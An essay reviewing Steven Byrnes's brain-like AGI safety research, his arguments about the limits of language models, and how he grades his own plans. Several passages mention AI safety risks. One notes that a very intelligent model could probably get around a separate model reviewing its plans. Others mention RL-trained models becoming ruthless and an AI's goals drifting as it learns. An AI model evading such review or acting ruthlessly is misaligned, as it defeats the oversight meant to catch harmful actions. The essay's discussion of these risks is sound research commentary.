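A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the change would be so abrupt. Brains learn partly by imitation, and developers could give a brain-like AI much more of it than any human gets, perhaps 10²⁶ calculations' worth on the best available data. They could also combine the new algorithm with a language model. The commenter thought progress would be smoother either way. Another commenter on the post, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, questioned whether the missing ingredient was in the cortex. Language models have nothing like the areas below it, so this commenter expected AGI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM" (large language model).

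The first objection is serious, because developers have an obvious reason to use every method that works. If they combine the two kinds of AI, they may get years of practice with partly brain-like systems, and Byrnes's reward function wouldn't have to be right the first time.

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a plateau in language models wouldn't mean AGI is too far away to worry about. He lists the discoveries that led to current models, including the transformer (the network design they use) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and says it matters how large a change AGI would need. If it needs only a change as large as one of the recent ones, it could be close. Byrnes expects a plateau but doesn't find it reassuring either, because he thinks what comes after language models will be more dangerous.

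### An elephant and Mount Everest

Byrnes published two arguments in 2026 about what language models can't do. In the second, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, published in July, he says that reinforcement learning (RL) contributes a lot to language models' abilities, but that imitating human writing contributes far more. Companies now use RL on models after the imitation stage. The model attempts problems in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and gets a reward when it succeeds.

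Byrnes gives several reasons. A model that imitates text learns something from every word, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may teach it little more than whether the attempt worked. By his estimate, reinforcement learning could use half the computing power and still supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points to the mostly readable notes that models write while reasoning. He would expect heavy reinforcement learning to turn these into gibberish, because the reward generally depends on the answer, not the notes. Finally, he notes that companies still pay for human examples for their models to imitate.

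He also cites a 2025 experiment by Yue and colleagues in which models without this reinforcement learning, given perhaps 1,000 tries, could generally solve the same problems as models with it. He warns that the experiment used older, openly available models. In contrast, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that enough reinforcement learning produces solutions the original model would never find, but Byrnes doesn't think they proved it.

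He compares the two contributions using invented numbers. Training that raises a model's chance of success from *p* to *q* supplies log₂(*q* / *p*) "bits of selection", the number of times the chance has doubled. In his example, a model that produces random text has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of solving a problem. Imitation raises this to one in 1,000, which takes 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which takes only about 10 more.

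But those 10 bits turn a program that almost always fails into one that usually works, which Byrnes acknowledges is a big deal in practice. One commenter added that a model learns many unimportant facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while its goals and reasoning ability might take up very little information and matter far more. Byrnes basically agreed. After another commenter asked why companies would spend so much on something so inefficient, he changed a heading that had said reinforcement learning contributed much less to a model's "capabilities". The new heading says only that reinforcement learning conveys less information.

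The argument therefore explains where a language model's knowledge comes from, but doesn't prove a permanent limit on what the model can do. Byrnes says that verifiable rewards may or may not be enough for language models to master a subject far from anything people have thought about, and that he hasn't seen it happen.

A commenter argued that a mathematical discovery often consists of one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes agreed that this is true of a small enough step. Mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand language models' recent results, such as one on the unit distance conjecture, and he compared this to learning a stranger's name. But a teenager who goes from her first number theory class to the most advanced research has to spend years building new concepts, and her later notes would have made no sense to her when she started.

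Mathematicians took 200 years to develop number theory from its beginnings to its current state. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning can in principle build knowledge on that scale, because AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours. But he doesn't think it has done so in language models. Those 200 years of mathematics consisted of small steps, though, and each generation learned the previous one's discoveries before making its own. So his case depends on whether language models can build on earlier discoveries in the same way.

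### Why a copy of a learner stops learning

Byrnes argues that they can't do it by imitation in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026. By continual learning he means building new ways of understanding the world on top of earlier ones, as people do over a career, and not just keeping track of new facts. His main thought experiment is about Breakout, an old Atari game:

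1. A program learns to play Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts out knowing nothing and improves over a million rounds of training. After each round it adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does.
2. A transformer watches all of this and learns to predict the program's next move.
3. The programmers freeze the transformer's weights, as companies do when they release a language model, and let it play by predicting what the program would do next.
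4. Both play ten million more moves. The original program keeps adjusting its weights and may discover strategies that nobody has shown it.
5. To keep up, the transformer would have to work out the effect of all those adjustments without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice.

Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm would learn over millions of steps is to run it. He likewise thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't go through the learning process that changed them.

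One commenter pointed out that language models can write themselves notes and read them later. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it, and is then given linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights. He strongly predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

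Byrnes assumes language models will stall because a transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a word. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and how to multiply them, and he thinks there are too few layers to do all of this from scratch. Writing notes doesn't help, because the notes are just more text that the model has to read with the same unchanged weights. A person studying a textbook can eventually understand it because her brain slowly changes as she reads.

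The commenter thought the right notes could help. A clear enough explanation might let the model grasp matrices in its first few layers, leaving the later layers for eigenvectors, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it. Neither of them could prove the point, which would take an experiment to settle.

The commenter's other, more damaging objection is that AI research may not need new concepts as deep as linear algebra, because the existing ones are good enough for a lot more progress. If so, a language model that can't learn as people do might still automate AI research and then help invent an algorithm that can. Byrnes could be right about what language models lack, but the limitation wouldn't last long.

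In the post, Byrnes also left open whether programmers could write code that regularly updates a language model's weights using its own work. He said that such a system's learning would come from the new code, not from imitation. In the comments he went further and predicted that a closed group of language models could never invent useful concepts and train themselves on the results. When a commenter cited a new system for mathematical research that seemed to contradict this, he wrote "Time will tell!" and withdrew from the argument.

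Another critic had long agreed with Byrnes that models with frozen weights wouldn't be enough, but found that relying on this view had made their predictions worse. They now lean weakly towards the view that small changes, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, will give it continual learning.

### What would count against him

A third commenter on the March post worried that Byrnes could have made the same argument ten years earlier about software tasks that take an expert eight hours, which language models can now do. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, uses such tasks to estimate the length of the jobs a model can complete half the time. Byrnes replied that those tasks require no new learning from a model trained on two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read, day and night. He said the model only has to combine existing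 knowledge.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks could measure reliably. Byrnes can give the same reply to this result, but the reply wouldn't hold for tasks of every length. He says people can't learn much in a minute but can learn a lot in a month. So a language model that reliably completed months-long projects in a subject its training had barely covered would be strong evidence against his view.

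In July, Byrnes said he finds it hard to turn his view into concrete predictions. He still believes that humans can figure things out in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He is confident that future language models couldn't wipe out humanity and then invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity even if the models didn't have to survive afterwards, but is less sure. These are real predictions, but waiting to see whether they are wrong would be dangerous.

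He has suggested two better tests. One is the linear algebra experiment, which nobody has run. It would be expensive, and removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would take out much of modern physics and computing. If the model then failed, it might be because it had learned too little about everything else. Researchers could get a clearer answer by withholding a smaller subject whose concepts also build on one another.

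Byrnes proposed the other test while arguing about research in which a transformer learns from recordings of another program's training. Some researchers say that their transformers learn how to learn in this way. Byrnes suggested ending the recordings well before the other program has finished improving, then checking whether the transformer goes on to find better strategies than any it has seen. If it only reaches the other program's level faster, it has learned the game but not how to learn. One commenter thought a published graph already showed a transformer finding better strategies, but looked again and agreed that it didn't. Another had a small network copy a strategy for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on 50-step games and kept learning until the 100th step, which is some progress but still far from inventing a new strategy.

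Byrnes hasn't said when he expects the plateau, so there is no date by which continued progress would prove him wrong. One commenter set a deadline for the opposing view, saying that if language models haven't fully automated AI research by 2030–2032, that would be strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm.

### Seth Herd's bet

Seth Herd, a coworker whom Byrnes thanks in both reviews, has similar interests but is preparing for a different kind of AI, on the assumption that language models will reach AGI. A correction from Herd led Byrnes to rewrite his posts on social drives. Herd spent 23 years in the laboratory of Randall O'Reilly, one of the neuroscientists who share Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch.

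Herd is trying to predict the first AI that could take control of the future from people. He puts the chance that it will be an improved language model at somewhere between 50% and 90%. He agrees with Byrnes that current models lack important human abilities, and expects developers to add three of them:

- memory that lasts, so that the model keeps learning while it works
- the ability to notice its own mistakes and uncertainty
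- what psychologists call executive function, which includes making plans and keeping to them

Herd calls the result "loosely brainlike". He expects developers to align it much as they align chatbots now, with a few additions, such as having a separate copy of the model review each plan before the AI acts on it. He thinks a very intelligent model could probably get around such a review, but that the review might be useful alongside other methods. He also warns that an AI's goals may change as it learns, so a model that was safe at release might not stay safe.

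His forecasts have been mixed. In 2023 he expected programs such as AutoGPT, which gave language models memory and had them plan their own work, to become useful quickly, and they didn't. He was right that step-by-step reasoning would be important. He accepts that something like Byrnes's brain in a basement could still overtake language models.

Byrnes and Herd disagree less about what language models lack than about whether developers can add it. Herd has the advantage that companies are already trying to add it, and he can study each attempt. If Byrnes is right, those attempts will keep producing better tools that still can't build up new knowledge as people do.

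### If language models got there first

If language models did reach AGI, the usefulness of Byrnes's work would depend on how they got there. If imitating human writing were enough, most of his work would no longer be useful. A model that has learned from human writing already has human concepts and many human habits, so its developers would have less need to recreate compassion through a reward. They would have little use for his theory of how the hypothalamus recognises a person, because language models have no hypothalamus and learn about people from text.

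If language models reached AGI mainly through reinforcement learning, Byrnes's argument that this kind of training makes AIs ruthless would become more relevant. The Bing chatbot of 2023 had learned only by imitation, and he describes its misbehaviour as having "a very human flavor of craziness". He thinks newer models are sometimes ruthless because reinforcement learning weakens the niceness they learned from imitation, and he expects the problem to grow as companies use more of it. If he is wrong about language models in this way, his work on reward functions would be more useful to the people who build them.

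His work on how desires hold up under continuous learning would also carry over. Herd's problem of an AI whose goals change as it learns resembles one Byrnes found in Plan Type 1, where a concept such as "human flourishing" may stop fitting the world. Solving either problem requires a way to keep a good goal stable without making it too rigid.

Language models might also invent brain-like AGI. Developers would then need a safe reward function for it sooner than if people had to discover the algorithm without their help, and Byrnes doesn't have one.

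## How Byrnes grades his own work, and what a reader can check

Byrnes has no brain-like AGI to test his reward functions on, so readers have to judge his progress largely by what he writes about it. His reviews help because they include his plans, which readers can compare with his later posts.

The table covers the main plans from the three reviews, a post he meant to write during 2025, and the project he chose in July 2026.

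| Plan | Stated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more time proposing mechanisms for social instincts and matching them to the brain | December 2022 | He published pseudocode for laughter in 2023 and a proposed circuit for compassion and spite in 2024 |
| Follow up a post on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs | December 2022 | In December 2025 he still hadn't decided whether to change the post |
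| Think more about how to raise an AGI | December 2022 | Training environments were still part of his plan for 2026, and he made some suggestions that July |
| Go back to the larger problem of making AGI safe | December 2024 | He did this in 2025 |
| Return to social instincts afterwards | December 2024 | He wrote three posts about social drives in 2025, but left most of his neuroscience on hold |
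| Probably turn some blog posts into a paper for a neuroscience journal in spring 2025 | December 2024 | He posted preprints, but apparently no journal paper appeared |
| Write about worlds with many AGIs | During 2025 | He gave up |
| Work out what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do | December 2025 | He spent four months on it and reached a favourite plan that he expects to fail |
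| Keep working on continuous learning and concept extrapolation | December 2025 | He restated much of the problem as two dilemmas, with tentative answers |
| Study why people's personalities differ | July 2026 | He had published nothing on it by the end of August, judging by his titles |

Byrnes at least started on nearly all the broad plans, but the three specific pieces of writing (the follow-up, the journal paper and the post on many AGIs) don't seem to have appeared. This may be partly because broad plans are easier to carry out. For example, he could carry out a plan to think about concept extrapolation on his own, but he needed a journal to accept his paper.

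He also gave unequal attention to the two steps he set himself for 2026. He focused mostly on the question about social instincts, which belongs to Plan Type 2. The other step, concept extrapolation, is his main worry about Plan Type 1. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he declared Plan Type 1 out of scope and added in brackets that he was much more pessimistic about it than about Plan Type 2. He hadn't clearly preferred either plan in December, so this is one of the clearest changes in his opinion that year, though it is easy to miss.

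### Three pieces of writing that didn't appear

In 2022, Byrnes published a post on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs, and he hoped to explain how comments and correspondence had changed his mind on the subject. In a footnote to the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he says he has gone back and forth many times on whether to change anything in the post. In July 2026 he referred readers to a section of his *Foom & Doom 1* on a related point, "and maybe also" to the 2022 post. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the post he still believes. This matters because he now judges every plan for AGI partly by whether it would protect the world from other people's AGIs.

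The post on worlds with many AGIs would have covered some of the same topics. When a reader of the 2024 review asked about such worlds, Byrnes said he had no grand framework for them and preferred to think with ordinary ideas such as incentives, competition and coordination problems. He tried to write the post in 2025 but was left with a lot of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then, writing *Foom & Doom 1* had made him more confident that a single superintelligence will end up in control, so he decided that such worlds were probably beside the point.

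This is a sensible way to choose between projects if he is right about the single superintelligence. But people often become more confident in an argument by writing it down, whether or not they have learned anything new. He may also need the work he abandoned, because if human social instincts work well only where there is a balance of power, as he fears, an AGI would need other agents about as strong as itself.

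There is only indirect evidence on whether Byrnes published the peer-reviewed paper he planned. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he said he would probably rework some of his posts into one that spring. The 2025 edition covers his year in detail, down to his podcast appearances, but doesn't mention such a paper. He did put the introductory series on a preprint server that year. Zenodo still listed *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a preprint when he posted its third version in May 2026. Authors don't always change that label after a journal accepts their work, but there is no sign that a journal has accepted this paper.

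A commenter on the 2024 review liked the idea of a journal paper, and thought Byrnes could leave out AI safety and present his ideas to neuroscientists as a theory of how part of the mind works. A paper would also have given readers a check that they can't easily get elsewhere. Most of his readers can judge whether his account of compassion fits their own lives, but few know enough about the hypothalamus to notice a mistake. A journal's reviewers might notice one. His claims about the hypothalamus are also the part of his work that other people's experiments can show to be wrong.

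### What he counts as progress

Byrnes mostly measures progress by how much less confused he is. In a comment on the original post of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he feels "inordinately proud" of it. The problem had puzzled him since 2019, and he had taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it. He felt he was trying to get through "a wall of impenetrable mystery" before the post, and that he was filling in gaps and tidying up his descriptions a year later. He has also added a note to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, his 2022 post on the problem, saying he thinks he has since made good progress.

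Readers can confirm part of this. In 2022 Byrnes had some practice examples and said he didn't know the answer, and in 2024 he published a specific circuit. But a person can also stop feeling confused after finding a wrong theory that satisfies them. Byrnes had already published ideas about parts of this problem in late 2023 and April 2024, and he later called the first flawed and the second wrong.

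As evidence of his "deconfusion" about reward functions in 2025, Byrnes cites a glossary of terms, such as "behaviourist" rewards and "over-sculpting". He invented or started using all of them that year and now finds them indispensable. The terms show that he has learned to make distinctions he didn't make before. They would be better evidence if other researchers also found them indispensable, or used them to solve a problem they couldn't solve before.

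In 2025 Byrnes kept a list of things he thought he had learned, but he didn't publish it. That is reasonable for something he wrote to encourage himself, but readers can't see how important the items were or how many he still believed in December. He has already changed his mind about some of what he published that year, so he may have changed it about some of the list too.

Much of each review is a list of what he wrote, which is easy to check and shows that he works steadily and finishes a great deal. The lists also show what he got out of his dead ends, such as the eight-part series from 2024 on how people understand their own minds. But the number of posts is a poor measure of how close he is to aligning an AGI, because he could write a good post every week about something that turns out not to matter.

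Byrnes could say more about how he spends his time. For 2022 he gave a rough split between his main project, other research and outreach, introduced with "I dunno". Neither of the later reviews gives a similar split, though by 2025 he was using time-tracking software. He mentions only a few small amounts, such as a day or two on a reply to another blog's theory of innate drives, and the week on heritability. If he published the totals, readers could see how much of 2025 he spent on the problem he describes as wading through mud.

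Byrnes reports how hard the work felt, even when that is unflattering, and his reports are a kind of evidence. But making slow progress feels much the same as being stuck, so readers have to take his word that he wasn't stuck.

Byrnes had long arguments on Twitter with Matt Clancy and Konrad Kording about the economics of superintelligence, and reports in his 2025 review that he doesn't seem to have persuaded either of them.

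### Standards without numbers

In the three reviews, Byrnes gives neither a probability that he will succeed nor a number that would count as success. He gives few dates besides the years themselves and the spring in which he hoped to write the journal paper. Where he mentions how optimistic other researchers are, he only jokes about his own estimate of humanity's chances. He compares the situation to a film three-quarters over, in which the hero has lost his powers and is trapped in another dimension, and the audience can't imagine how the writers will get him out.

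Byrnes does set standards in words. The clearest is his description of what a solution to the problem of social instincts would look like. A reader can see that his 2024 circuit only partly fits that description.

His goal for 2026 is much harder to miss. He wants to make progress towards either solving the alignment problem or proving that no solution exists, and almost any competent year of research would do that. If an idea works, it brings him closer to a solution, and if it fails, he can count the failure as progress towards showing there isn't one.

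John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes more risks in *The Plan* (2022), an update on a research programme he had described a year earlier. He had given the programme a better than even chance of working before AGI kills everyone, and had privately expected it to take about eight years, three on theory and five on putting the theory into practice. A year later, he put the time remaining at seven years. He had also hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 for finding "natural abstractions" (roughly, concepts that many different minds would arrive at) in simulated environments, and he says this basically didn't happen. He gives a 40% chance that within one or two years alignment researchers would mostly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Some of these numbers are less firm than they look, since he says his sense of being on schedule is a gut feeling.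 But he could tell that he had missed his target, and other people could check his forecast about the field.

### The mistakes he has admitted

Byrnes corrects himself often and in public. In the 2022 review, he said he had found mistakes in the neuroscience half of the introductory series through his reading since the summer. He wasn't much bothered, because he thought none of them affected how people should think about AGI safety and because nearly all were in passages he had marked as especially speculative. He said he felt more proud of having made progress than annoyed at having been wrong, and invited readers to tell him if that was the wrong attitude.

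If Byrnes is right about where the mistakes were, that is a good reason to trust his warnings, because it would mean he can tell which of his claims are shaky before he finds out they are wrong. But the review doesn't list the mistakes, so a reader who wants to check has to go through the changelogs in the series.

He has had the most trouble with one post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, about whose approval people want. He published the original in late 2023 and replaced it in June 2024, and the 2024 review calls the original "flawed". In November 2024, in the sketch of his circuit, he wrote "Whoops, I've changed my mind!" about the rule in the new version. The 2025 review mentions "an important correction" to the post without saying what was wrong. Byrnes has therefore changed his account of the drive for approval at least three times in about two years. This drive is one of the most important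 parts of his theory, because he traces pride, honesty and norm-following to it.

He usually records his changes, but not always in the same form. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, his own list of highlights, notes that he revised the laughter post in December 2024. For the valence post, the list gives only the date of the replacement, so a reader wouldn't know there had been an earlier version. In the changelog for the sketch of his circuit, he summarises his edits in a sentence and offers old versions on request.

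Seth Herd found another mistake, which Byrnes calls critical, in an early draft of the two posts on social drives. It led to "a complete rethink and rewrite" before they were published. Byrnes doesn't say what the mistake was. It is reassuring that he shows his drafts to people who can find such mistakes, and he thanks at least half a dozen other collaborators and test readers by name. But he had drafted the posts without noticing the problem himself, so it matters a good deal who reads his work before he publishes it. He now also shows almost every finished draft to a language model, though he says its advice is usually bad and only occasionally good.

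The July 2026 notes describe a subtler mistake. In 2025, Byrnes had come to associate under-sculpting, in which some of an AGI's training stops before its desires fully match its rewards, with an AGI that isn't ruthless. He still thinks what he published about it was correct, but he now rejects the wider lesson he had privately drawn. He now thinks that when somebody refuses to let distant aliens die in exchange for a small benefit, it is mainly because their reward depends on believing the aliens are happy. Under-sculpting by itself produces things like phobias and an aversion to risk. Readers could hardly have caught this mistake, because it was mainly in his thinking.

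He found the 2022 mistakes during months of reading neuroscience, where he could check his ideas against other people's experiments. He found the later ones when he reconsidered his ideas or when somebody argued with him. For example, an autistic reader's experience eventually led him to correct his theory of laughter. So the mistakes he has found in his alignment work are ones that careful people can find by thinking and talking. Nobody can yet find any mistakes that only an experiment on a brain-like AGI would reveal.

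### What other people have said

The most substantial outside judgement is a long comment reviewing the 2024 post, almost certainly by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents. The reviewer mentions "my COSI proposal" and the theory that "the LTA" (learning-theoretic agenda) is constructing. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, describes that agenda as Kosoy's.

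The reviewer describes Byrnes's goal as reverse-engineering the human utility function, or at least its central features. They doubt anyone will find an explicit version that programmers could write into an AI, but they think the research could be very useful for two other reasons.

One is that alignment is a relation between an AI and a person, so a mathematical definition of it needs a theory of agents that covers both people and machines. Comparing the theory with brain science is a promising way to make sure it covers people. The other is that it may be impossible to guarantee that a competitive AI is aligned if it starts out knowing nothing about people. Its designers might have to supply a few facts, such as roughly how much computing a human brain does. To get those facts from brain science, they would need a reliable way to translate between neuroscience and the mathematics.

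The doubt is partly about something Byrnes isn't trying to do, since a utility function describes what an agent wants and he is looking for the innate drives behind those wants. But he does hope his ideas will end up in an AGI's source code. The reviewer values his work for reasons that don't depend on that hope, so if the reviewer is right, his neuroscience could be useful even if Plan Type 2 fails. The reviewer would like him to engage more with the mathematics, but realises this would be difficult. The reviewer is judging whether the research is worth doing, not whether his proposed circuit is correct.

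*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of dozens of research programmes, calls Byrnes's work the newest version of "a sustained and novel agenda". It estimates that one person works on it full-time. The survey compares programmes using a set of standard alignment problems, and it lists only one that his work could help with, which is that human values are fragile and hard to specify. The entry for "Critiques" of his work is "Not found".

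That last entry could mislead, because people have criticised Byrnes at length, but mostly in the comments under his posts, where a survey could easily miss them. The same survey says it found no critiques of several other programmes either. The following year's edition gives brain-like AGI safety its own entry, with six pieces of work, but says that its compilers weren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. That is enough time to learn what a programme is trying to do, but too little to judge whether a theory of the hypothalamus is right.

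Other comments on the reviews are mostly friendly. One reader of the 2024 post argued that imitating the brain might be the shortest way to give an AI human values, because imitating it had worked before. The reader pointed to the researchers who built neural networks in the 1980s and eventually did better than those who tried to build intelligence from pure logic. The comparison leaves out a large advantage those researchers had over Byrnes. They could run each network and drop the designs that didn't learn, but he can't test a reward function for an AGI that way.

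Readers may not learn much from other safety researchers' praise. Byrnes notes in the 2025 review that nearly everybody trying to make AGI safe believes many of the others are making things worse. He believes this about many of them and assumes they believe it about him. He adds that the two positions aren't equivalent, because he is right and they are wrong, and then writes "(nervous laughter)". When a commenter wondered what he thought of their own work, he said his considered opinion was "beats me". His gut reaction was to cheer them on, but he suspected this was loyalty to his own side.

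### Whether targets would suit this work

There is a good case for reviewing this kind of research without numbers. Byrnes doesn't know whether a brain-like AGI can be made safe at all, so a forecast that he would solve the problem by 2030 would be mostly invented. A target number of puzzles to solve in 2025 would also have given him a reason to stay with neuroscience instead of moving to alignment, where he thought he could do more good.

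Records like this are also unusual. A reader of Wentworth's update wrote that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach to alignment had been "sorely lacking". Without Byrnes's reviews, hardly anybody would know that he had meant to write a journal paper.

But this way of reporting lets him choose which of his plans to revisit. He apologised in the main text for abandoning the post on many AGIs, but he covered the 2022 follow-up in a footnote and didn't mention the journal paper. He also skipped the review for 2023. There is no sign that he did so because the year went badly, and his account of 2025 suggests that he doesn't avoid writing about hard years. Still, readers can't compare his hopes for 2023 with his own assessment of that year.

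He could set targets for small things without knowing whether the large problem has a solution. For example, he could have said in December 2024 how likely he was to submit the paper by June, or in December 2025 what discovery would make him give up on Plan Type 1. He could then begin each review with the previous year's list and report what happened to every item, including the ones he dropped.

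Probabilities would not help much at first. Suppose he gave each of five plans an 80% chance and completed three. Even if his estimates were exactly right, he would complete three or fewer about 26% of the time, so the result would be only weak evidence of overconfidence. With one short list a year, it would take many years to tell whether his estimates were good. The list itself would be useful immediately, because it would be a record of what he had planned.

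Byrnes relies on other people to tell him when he is going wrong. In all three reviews, he asks anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to say so. Readers have influenced his work in smaller ways, such as when Sharmake Farah's questions led him to write two posts in 2025, but none of the reviews mentions anybody persuading him to change his main project. It would be hard for outsiders to argue that he should stop working on a problem, because they would need to know how much time he had spent on it, what he had learned, and what he would accept as a sign of failure. His reviews leave out much of that.
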